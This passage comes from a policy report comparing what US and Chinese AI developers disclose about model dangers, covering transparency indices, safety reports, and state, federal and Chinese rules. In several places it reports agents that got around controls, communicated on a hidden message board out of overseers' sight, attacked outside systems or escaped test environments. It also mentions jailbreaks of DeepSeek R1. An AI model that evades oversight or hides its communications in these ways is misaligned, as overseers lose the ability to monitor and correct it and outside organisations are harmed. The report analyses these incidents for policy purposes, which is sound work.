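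The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the companies quoted in their support, wants caution about disclosure but no slowdown in research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that people can trust encryption only after experts have tried hard to break it. She says developers should coordinate with governments and cryptographers before revealing a threat to systems in use, so there is time to fix them. She also argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making mathematical discoveries, because nobody can assume these will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though she also received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the theory of cryptography.

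Goldwasser's argument is very convincing for research on the new standards. The world is about to depend on them, and a flaw found now is much easier to fix than one found in 2035. The cryptographer Matthew Green made a similar point in July, when he wrote that there could not be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes (quoted in Willison, 2026). The argument is weaker for turning a known weakness in old encryption into a practical attack. Defenders already know that they should replace the old methods, so they would learn little from a working attack except how urgent the job is, and a thief could use it at once. A pause on that work alone would keep most of the benefits she describes. If the NSA asked for a halt to all cryptography research, as the *Times* reported, it asked for too much. Its officials may have had a second motive, since an agency that breaks codes benefits when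 a weakness stays secret.

### Publishing figures for the whole industry

Some technical information is much less sensitive than an attack on encryption. Fist and colleagues want AI companies to publish more about the science of AI progress, such as how much comes from better data, better algorithms or larger models. They argue that these industry-wide figures are "likely well understood by most or all frontier AI companies" in both countries. Publishing them would therefore inform governments and independent researchers without changing the balance between the United States and China. They make an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies do not know about. They want companies to publish the figures voluntarily.

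The small American lead strengthens the case for disclosing older, averaged data. If the best Chinese developers are four to seven months behind, they have already rediscovered most of what American companies knew a year ago. A congressional committee would learn a great deal from an average of last year's training costs, while Chinese developers would learn little.

But rivals may not already know what a leader discloses. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic's models took less computing power than outsiders had typically estimated. Chinese companies may have made better private estimates. If they hadn't, they learned that a developer short of chips can get closer to the frontier than they had thought, which helps them decide whether to use scarce computing power for a larger model or for better algorithms. Kaplan published only one company's figures, so this doesn't refute a claim about industry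 averages, but it does show that a number can help a rival without revealing any method.

Averages also hide less when few companies contribute. If only OpenAI and Anthropic supplied figures, each could work out the other's exactly by subtracting its own share. A Chinese company outside the group could not, so the average could reveal more to American rivals than to China. If Google and Meta also contributed, each company could work out only the average of the other three.

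Old figures that cover several companies would probably reveal little to rivals, but this is doubtful for new figures. Companies could delay publication by at least the length of the lead in the relevant skill, and send current figures to the government privately. With a lead of four to seven months, annual figures published six months after the end of each year would reveal little. If the lead grew to two years, as Anthropic hopes, the industry would have stopped using the models by the time their figures were safe to publish.

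## What American and Chinese developers publish about their models

DeepSeek and Alibaba publish more than OpenAI and Anthropic about how they build their models, but much less about the harm those models could do. Whether a leading Chinese developer would be less open therefore depends on the kind of openness. A company can release a model's weights, explain how it trained the model, publish tests for dangerous capabilities or report incidents, but doing one of these is a weak predictor of doing the others.

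### Points for transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company earns one point per indicator by disclosing a particular fact, such as the size of its training data or who tested the model before release. The index began at Stanford in 2023, and this edition was the first to include Chinese companies. It covered models that were flagships in May 2025, including DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen 3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3.

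DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, according to the blog post *Do know about the AI transparency index?* The five American companies in the race average 33, only four points above the two Chinese ones. The average for all nine American companies is higher, but it includes IBM, which scored 95, and Writer, which scored 72. Both sell mainly to businesses, and neither is a frontier developer.

The companies differ much more in what they disclose than in their total scores. The table's third column gives the combined points for training data, computing power and basic facts about the model, and the last column gives those for risks, safeguards and monitoring after release.

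| Company | Total (of 100) | Building the model (of 30) | Dangers and safeguards (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 4 | 11 |
| Google | 41 | 5 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 12 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 10 | 2 |
| Meta | 31 | 10 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 7 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0 |

DeepSeek's results closely resemble Meta's. Like DeepSeek's model, Meta's flagship at the time, Llama 4, was open-weight. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see its size and design, so a company reveals little extra by describing them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's results showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that a company's business model explains what it publishes at least as well as its nationality does.

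The scoring favours companies that put work into it. OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote their own reports for the index, while the researchers searched for information about Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba themselves. All 13 companies could then dispute their scores, which rose by about ten points on average. Wan and colleagues also warn that some indicators may assume a Western model of oversight, and that their searches may have missed Chinese material, although a Chinese speaker on the team did an extra round of searches. These biases could easily produce a four-point gap in the total, but they are much less likely to explain why OpenAI got 12 points for dangers and safeguards and Alibaba got none.

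A high total is also weak evidence that a company is open about its models' dangers. Only five of the 100 indicators are about risks, so a company could score 95 without disclosing anything about them.

### Weights and training methods

DeepSeek still publishes model weights. It released V4.1-Flash on September 10, 2026, under the MIT License, which lets anyone use the weights commercially, as Franzen (2026) reported for the technology site VentureBeat. Four days later, it began sending all requests for its previous flagship, V4-Pro, to the new model, according to a summary on PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developer forum.

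The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives enough detail for a competitor to copy much of the design. For example, it explains how DeepSeek shrank the working memory a model keeps of the text it has already read, which becomes large for long documents. DeepSeek cut this memory to a quarter of its size in the earlier V4-Flash by having many layers of the network reuse what an earlier layer stored and by storing each number in four bits. The report also gives the equations, the layer count, the amount of training data (45 trillion tokens, or pieces of text) and a step-by-step algorithm for one part of training. DeepSeek writes that Zhipu and Moonshot had confirmed the value of one of its training techniques in their own reports, so Chinese developers are evidently reading each other's work.

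No frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google comes with anything similar. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most three of the index's 34 points for the resources behind a model, while DeepSeek earned at least seven.

DeepSeek is much less open about its training data, though. It writes that V4.1-Flash's post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason and use tools, contains no new algorithms and that all the substantive changes are in the data. Like nearly every developer, DeepSeek keeps its training data to itself, so competitors can read about its methods but cannot get the data behind those changes. DeepSeek and Alibaba each scored only two of 12 points for explaining where the data for R1 and Qwen 3 came from, and Anthropic scored three.

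### Grades for safety

For the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. They averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). The table shows the overall score and the scores for the three areas most closely related to disclosure.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
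|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The gap between the countries is much wider here. The five American companies average 1.78, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. Even so, Zhipu and Alibaba both scored higher than xAI, and a European company scored lowest.

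This index rewards public documents and voluntary commitments, which are more common in the United States. The indicators for information sharing include signing the European Union's code of practice, reporting to a G7 process and endorsing a statement against superintelligence. The companies could also fill in a survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Zhipu responded, and the reviewers called it more transparent than its Chinese peers.

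The institute tried to correct for national differences by giving its seven reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each area, and one of them, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. But it concedes that it often cannot tell a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't describe them. This limitation matters less for the claim about secrecy than it would for a claim about safety, because a company that tests carefully and tells nobody is still secretive.

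### What comes with a new model

The most direct way to compare developers is by the documents they publish with their models. The Future of Life Institute reviewed those published with each company's flagship model as of spring 2026. The table summarizes its findings on the dangers that matter most for pausing and disclosure.

| Model | Hacking | Biological and chemical weapons | AI research and loss of control |
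|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | About as capable as Opus 4.6 | Needs strong safeguards, but below the threshold for novel weapons | Cannot replace researchers; "very low" risk from misaligned behaviour, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | "High", below "Critical" | "High", below "Critical" | Below "High" for improving itself; slightly more misaligned than earlier models |
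| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Reached the alert level, below the danger threshold | Below the alert level | Below the alert level |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Moderate | High before safeguards, moderate or lower after | Moderate or lower |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Test scores, no risk level | Test scores, no risk level | Scores for deception; nothing on AI research |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | One test score | Nothing | Nothing |
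| DeepSeek V4 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Zhipu and Anthropic have treated the same test differently. CyberGym measures whether a model can find weaknesses in real software. Zhipu reported GLM-5's score of 43.2% as an achievement, while Anthropic ran the test on Opus 4.7 as part of its assessment of hacking risk.

All the companies in the table have since released newer models. OpenAI announced in September that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, a much more alarming disclosure than anything in the GPT-5.5 document. DeepSeek did not change its practice. The table of contents of its V4.1-Flash report runs from architecture to limitations and future directions, with no section on safety, misuse or dangerous capabilities. Zhipu changed its practice in August, when it published its own hacking results for GLM-5.3 while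 delaying the release of the weights.

The American documents have serious weaknesses too. The companies choose most of the tests and assign the risk levels themselves, and almost none gets a truly independent review. None of the nine companies tested its flagship in a human uplift trial, which compares what people can do with and without the model's help. Anthropic ran such trials on Opus 4.6 but dropped them for Opus 4.7, and OpenAI has not mentioned one since GPT-5. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testers finished their work on GPT-5.5 only after employees had been using the model widely for some time. Still, readers can find these faults because the companies wrote down what they did, while DeepSeek V4's release included no similar account.

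### DeepSeek's paper in *Nature*

DeepSeek has published a safety report once. *Nature* published its paper on R1 in September 2025, after peer review. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek added details about its training data and the model's safety that were missing from the version it released in January.

DeepSeek acknowledged in its R1 paper that people could trick the model into producing dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning made such plans more workable. It also warned that anyone with the weights could train away the model's protections. DeepSeek tested R1 on harmful requests, including requests in many languages and attempts to get around its refusals. It rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and higher when DeepSeek's filtering system was running. People who download the weights do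 not have to use that filter.

These tests mostly measured whether R1 would refuse, and they show much less about what it could do if it didn't. They did not measure whether R1 could break into a network by itself or help a trained biologist get past a difficult step. OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing tests of that kind. The paper is good evidence that DeepSeek can write about its models' dangers and that Chinese secrecy rules did not stop it from doing so in 2025. It is also evidence that DeepSeek did so because a journal asked. DeepSeek released V4 and V4.1-Flash without journal review or a safety report.

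### What outsiders can find out

Open weights partly make up for the missing reports, because other people can run the tests. Most of what the public knows about the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from CAISI and AISI, the American and British government testers, which did not need the developers' permission to test the models.

Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation that helped write the Chinese risk framework of July 2025, launched a public platform for monitoring frontier risks that November. It covers Chinese, American and European models in four areas: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia scores what a model can do and how well it resists misuse, then combines the two into a measure of risk. In its first report, the highest risk scores in all four areas had risen over the previous year. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and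 American models against the July framework's thresholds in 2025 and found none in the red zone, where developers should stop. It could not rule out that most of them were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry.

Outside testers can begin only when a company releases a model, so DeepSeek may know for months that a model is dangerous before AISI can find out. Outside testers also see only the finished model, so they could not have discovered the training that Anthropic threw away in February or the message board that OpenAI's agents used.

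Outsiders can in some ways learn more about a released Chinese model than a released American one. A researcher with the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro can remove its safeguards, study its internal workings and repeat a test next year on exactly the same model. A researcher studying Claude or GPT has to rely on the access the company grants. Chinese openness helps people who have the skills and chips to use it, but a government official deciding what to do in the week of a release may have nothing to read about the model.

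### Reports of incidents

American developers' record of disclosure is strongest on incidents. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic described how their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI regularly reports on how criminals and governments misuse its products. The transparency index has seven points for monitoring after release, including two for disclosing security incidents and misuse. OpenAI earned five of the seven and Anthropic four, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and the American developer xAI earned none.

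The Future of Life Institute mentions an incident at Alibaba in which an AI system took actions nobody had authorised. Its reviewers thought Alibaba had handled the incident properly and was more open than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Yet Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Max without any such information, so comparing release documents can miss what a company discloses elsewhere.

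The American reports were less voluntary than they look. The victims of OpenAI's agents could have gone public even if OpenAI had not. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure, and it took months to mention its earlier training problems. But it then published several cases that outsiders seemed unlikely to discover.

A developer of open-weight models also has less to report because it sees less of how its models are used. DeepSeek can monitor what people do in its own app, but not what they do with copies running on other computers. This explains why it might publish little about misuse by customers, but not its silence about what its models do during training and testing, which it can observe in full. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Chinese companies' agents have escaped from test environments as the American ones did.

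### Whether a follower has less to report

One defence of the Chinese developers is that their models are weaker. If American models are the first to become dangerous, American companies will write the first warnings, and a company four to seven months behind may have little to add. DeepSeek says that V4.1-Flash still trails the largest models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge, which is relevant to biological weapons.

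Weaker models cannot be the whole reason some Chinese releases omit tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI tested o3 for such capabilities in spring 2025 and published the results with the model. By that December, DeepSeek-V3.2 had almost caught up with o3 on Epoch AI's index. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger version of DeepSeek's next model beats V3.2 on most tests of reasoning and code. DeepSeek V4 was therefore probably at least as capable as o3, yet its release included no tests of the kind OpenAI had published a year earlier.

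A model from a developer that is behind can also create a danger that the leader's model did not. Anthropic could cut off anyone who misused Mythos Preview. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as good at hacking, but its weights are public, so Moonshot cannot cut off people who run their own copies. A report on an open-weight model should cover how easily people can remove its safeguards, and Moonshot cannot get that information from American documents about closed models.

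DeepSeek also claims that V4.1-Flash is nearly as useful as closed frontier models, writing that it matches them on "the vast majority of benchmarks" and can complete over 95% of real-world tasks. If the model is close enough to the frontier to replace American models at work, it is hard to argue that it is too far behind to need testing for misuse.

The other half of the defence is stronger, because American companies do keep their best models and nearly all their methods secret, and the unreleased models matter most for the risk of losing control. Anthropic's December charts showed how capable three internal models were, but they gave far less information than a system card would. DeepSeek may have secret models as well. On the available evidence, American companies are more open than Chinese ones about the dangers of their released models, but neither side tells the public much about the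 dangers of its unreleased ones.

### From follower to leader

Chinese developers have become slightly more closed as they have caught up. Moonshot attached licence conditions to Kimi K3 and released the weights of K3.1 Pro some weeks after the model. Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Alibaba kept its strongest model of 2025, Qwen3-Max, closed. DeepSeek has remained at least as open as before, publishing full weights and a long technical report for V4.1-Flash.

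The grades for information sharing also fell. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Zhipu and DeepSeek each got a C- and Alibaba a D+. Six months later, Zhipu and Alibaba got a D and DeepSeek a D-. Anthropic and OpenAI also dropped one step each. The indicators had not changed, but the panel had gained a member and reviewers can weigh the evidence as they like, so Alibaba's one-step drop and Zhipu's two-step drop may mean very little, though DeepSeek's three-step drop is harder to dismiss.

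The history of American developers suggests that companies change what they publish a great deal when their competitive position changes. OpenAI published GPT-3's design when it had few serious competitors and stopped publishing such details once others could profit from them. Of the six companies in all three editions of the transparency index, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025. The researchers made many of the indicators stricter between those years, but this applied to all six companies, and AI21 Labs still rose from 25 to 66.

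When a developer that is behind publishes its methods, the leader learns little from them. DeepSeek's current openness about its weights and methods is poor evidence of how it would behave if it were ahead, because it would then have the same reasons for secrecy that OpenAI has now.

DeepSeek's silence about dangers might seem to be better evidence of what it would disclose if it took the lead. A follower loses almost nothing by publishing a hacking score, since the leader passed that level months ago. If DeepSeek won't publish such results now, it seems even less likely to do so when they could alarm foreign governments or show rivals what is possible.

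Meta is the best reason for doubt. In 2025 it was an open-weight follower that disclosed about as little on dangers as DeepSeek did. In 2026 it published a report on Muse Spark with more than 50 pages on hacking, weapons and loss of control. By then Meta had new leadership, and California had begun to require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. DeepSeek published its safety report when *Nature*'s reviewers asked for one. Both companies disclosed more when somebody with influence over them asked, so how much a Chinese developer in the lead would disclose probably depends on who could make demands of it and whether the Chinese government wanted the answers in public.

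Releasing weights matters more than either index suggests. If a Chinese developer took the lead and stopped releasing them, CAISI and AISI could no longer test its models without permission, and Concordia could test only what the company chose to sell. If that developer were DeepSeek, outsiders would know less about its models than they do today, even if it published twice as much about dangers.

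## What each government requires developers to reveal

California requires the largest AI developers to publish part of what they learn about their models' dangers. Before releasing a chatbot to the public, developers in China must satisfy regulators that it will not produce forbidden content. In both countries, the most sensitive reports go to officials, and the public sees little of them.

### California and New York

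The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any important change to it within 30 days. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can publish these summaries in a system card, so companies that already wrote one had little to add. The bigger change is that a company now breaks the law if it ignores its own framework or misleads people about a catastrophic risk.

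California's law lets developers set their own danger thresholds. The state can fine a company for breaking a strict framework but not for writing a vague one, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

Other reports go only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Developers also have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if lives are in immediate danger. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office will publish an annual summary with anonymised totals, though so few companies qualify that it may have to leave out a lot to avoid identifying them.

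Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text from the New York State Senate (2026) copies much of California's law, including the secrecy of incident reports. But it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they have good reason to believe it happened. A new state office can also add reporting duties later, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

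The fines are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York cut the RAISE Act's maximum fines by 90% before the act took effect, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. At its September revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

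Illinois, the third state with such a law, will require independent audits starting in 2028. New York's legislators had dropped a similar requirement. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that states have passed modest laws that mirror industry practice, while the strictest proposals failed.

### What the state laws would have caught

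California's law may not have required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. An incident is critical if tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, injures or kills someone. It is also critical if a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. None of this happened. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents got around controls, but lawyers could dispute whether they deceived anyone.

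Suppose the attack did count and OpenAI discovered it in late May, when one of its teams noticed the agents using a hidden message board. California's deadline would have passed in mid-June, more than a month before OpenAI told the public. New York's would have passed within days of the discovery. An early report might have led someone to ask questions before the agents reached Hugging Face in July. But a deadline only helps if the employees who notice something odd realise what it is. The leaders who restarted OpenAI's tests also did not know about the message board.

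The definition of catastrophic risk also omits some hacking. It covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but not a criminal using a model's discovery to rob a bank. The law therefore probably didn't require Anthropic and OpenAI to report the encryption weaknesses they took to the US government.

A larger gap comes from the threshold of 10^26 operations, which counts every stage of training. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. If his count also includes every stage, California does not require a risk report for most new Claude models, although Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. Epoch AI estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about 1/25 as many operations as the threshold. So the law might not cover Chinese models that nearly match the frontier, even if California could enforce it in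 Beijing. California's legislators foresaw part of this problem. They wrote that models behind the frontier might one day be dangerous enough to need another law, and told a state agency to review the definitions every year.

### Washington's private channels

The US federal government gets information from developers by agreement and keeps most of it confidential. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after postponing a nearly identical order in late May, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get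 it, under confidentiality and nondisclosure terms that protect the developers. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing.

The classified tests cover only hacking, so the government learns nothing specific from the order about biological dangers or a model's tendency to escape control. The order should shorten the American lead only slightly. Thirty days is a large part of a lead of four to seven months, but a developer can keep training its next model while officials test the current one.

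Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework, in a letter sent by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but wanted to see the standards and procedures. They also worried that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

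Developers can also volunteer their models for review by CAISI. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar arrangements under President Biden. Officials were not blocking releases under these agreements, but within weeks of the May agreements the government used export controls to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market. Companies will consider that when deciding whether to volunteer for a review.

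The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on September 29, adds checks on AI developers but no channel for reporting even alarming findings beyond a company's board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members who receive reports from the other layers. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The two-page accord adds no legal requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

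### The bills in Congress

Several federal bills would replace the state laws, which could strengthen or weaken disclosure. In December 2025, Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year override of state laws on model development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Senate negotiators have drafted a separate bill that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let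 Washington block unsafe models*.

Anthropic had meanwhile been showing members of Congress a confidential draft, which Politico published on October 16. Under the draft, independent evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. No other agency could suspend a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

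In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judges Anthropic's draft bill worse than the FRONTIER Act, which would also override California's and New York's laws. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects auditors to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that a court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on sale. Hashim praises the draft's provisions on security, escapes and AI that automates AI research.

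Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated ideas the company had advocated for months into legal language and omitted others it would like in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) was not reassured, because he thought that circulating a draft shows what a company would settle for. The only part Cimino promised to rewrite was the wording on state laws, which he called "not precise enough".

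Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved, since officials had kept two of its models off the market for weeks, but that does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves. If the evaluators' reports are to replace the ones California now requires, the quality of the evaluators is the most important thing in the bill. In his November 30 essay, Amodei asked for much more, including evaluators with employee-level access and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which Mowshowitz lists among the essay's five principles.

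### What China requires

Chinese regulation focuses on what an AI service might say to the public. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks to test for. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

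A developer must write at least 2,000 test questions and try the model on a random sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable, and the model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse. The CAC publishes the names of registered services (302 by the end of 2024) but not their test results. Companies that do not offer a service to the public in China are exempt, so a model used only internally needs no registration. California's law has gaps, but it requires developers to report on internal use.

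China addresses dangerous capabilities mainly in non-binding documents. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which technical bodies working with the CAC published in September 2025, warns of loss of control and of models that help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, but it carries no penalties. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed an industry alliance's commitments to test their models for dangers and to be more open about what the models can do. DeepSeek later released V4 without any published test for hacking or weapons capabilities, so the commitment to openness has had little visible effect at that company.

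China sets shorter deadlines than California for reporting incidents, but its rules cover different events. Since November 2025, organisations that run networks have had at most four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, or one hour if they run critical infrastructure. A leak of more than a million people's personal data counts as serious, but it is not clear that a training run in which a model learns to deceive its developer would count.

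A 2021 Chinese rule matters more for AI that is good at hacking. It requires companies to tell the industry ministry about security flaws in their own products within two days, and bars anyone from giving details of an undisclosed flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker. If a Chinese model found thousands of flaws, as Mythos Preview did, its developer could warn each foreign software company about flaws in that company's products, but could not easily run a project like Anthropic's, which gives foreign partners early access to a model's wider findings.

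| Rule | Main target | Who gets the information | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Weapons, hacking, loss of control | The public and a state office | Frameworks and test summaries, but no incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | The public and a state office | The same |
| US executive order (voluntary) | Hacking | The NSA and other agencies | Nothing required |
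| CAISI agreements (voluntary) | Hacking, misuse, national security | CAISI | Nothing required |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Hacking, biological and chemical dangers, alignment | Auditors and the company's board | Nothing required |
| Chinese registration | Political and other forbidden content | The CAC | Names of registered services |
| Chinese incident rules | Cyberattacks, failures and leaks | The CAC or other authorities | Nothing required |
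| Chinese commitments of 2024 (voluntary) | Model dangers in general | The public, in principle | Whatever each company chooses |

China may soon require more from developers. Its economic planning agency said on November 3, 2026, that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Because the life cycle includes training, the standards could apply to models before release. It is unclear whether anyone outside the government would see the results.

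Draft export controls could give the Chinese state more say over what developers make public. On October 16, the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, which would include DeepSeek's existing models, and simplifies licensing for new open-source exports. A future model that put China in the lead would not yet be public, so its open release would depend partly on whether the ministry granted a licence.

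### Whether a warning would get out

The argument that a Chinese developer's warnings would stay inside the state rests more on China's political and legal institutions than on its AI rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is also an office of the Communist Party. A 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law extended protection to "work secrets", unclassified information whose release could do harm. Censors can remove a leaked report, and an employee punished for leaking one cannot count on an independent court.

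In 2021, for example, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging tool, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the tool, as security researchers are supposed to do. Reuters reported that December that China's industry ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry. The penalty was mild, but it made clear to other companies that they should tell the ministry first. In a grimmer case from medicine, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in January 2020 for warning colleagues about the illness that became known as COVID-19.

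China does evidently allow some public discussion of AI dangers. DeepSeek described R1's safety problems in *Nature*, and Beijing-based Concordia AI publishes risk scores for Chinese models. But R1 gave China no secret advantage and did not embarrass any officials. A finding that the country's best model could break foreign encryption, or had escaped from a state laboratory, would be a much harder test of whether China allows such discussion.

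American institutions also keep much from the public. California keeps incident reports out of public records, the NSA's thresholds are classified, and the White House has not published its framework. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who warn the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but not those who go to a newspaper. American developers, unlike Chinese ones, must publish test summaries, but neither country requires incident reports to be made public.

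The countries differ more in what happens after officials decide to keep something quiet. In 2026, American news organisations reported that the NSA had asked for a pause in cryptography research, Politico published Anthropic's confidential bill, and 28 organisations publicly told the president that a secret framework was unacceptable. Employees of AI companies also signed the open letter on pacing. Nothing comparable has come out of a Chinese developer, so a serious danger at a leading Chinese company would probably stay hidden for longer. Disclosure in the US has not always been prompt either, as OpenAI took nearly two months to disclose what one of its teams had begun to notice in May.

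A Chinese regulator who received an alarming report could keep it secret and still order the model off the market the same day, without the court case that Anthropic's draft would require. Foreigners would depend on the regulator to recognise the danger to them as well.

### Competition with China as an argument against disclosure rules

American opponents of AI regulation often say that rules would hand the lead to China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls giving up safety oversight in return for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice", and traces it through government and industry. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation told Congress that the United States would otherwise lose the race. The House passed the ban, but it never became law. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry. OpenAI, commenting on the administration's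 AI plans, described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, thinks the bargain fails even for someone who cares only about national security. It works only if three assumptions hold:

1. The extra speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Regulation slows developers down considerably.
3. The country that races ahead without rules ends up safer.

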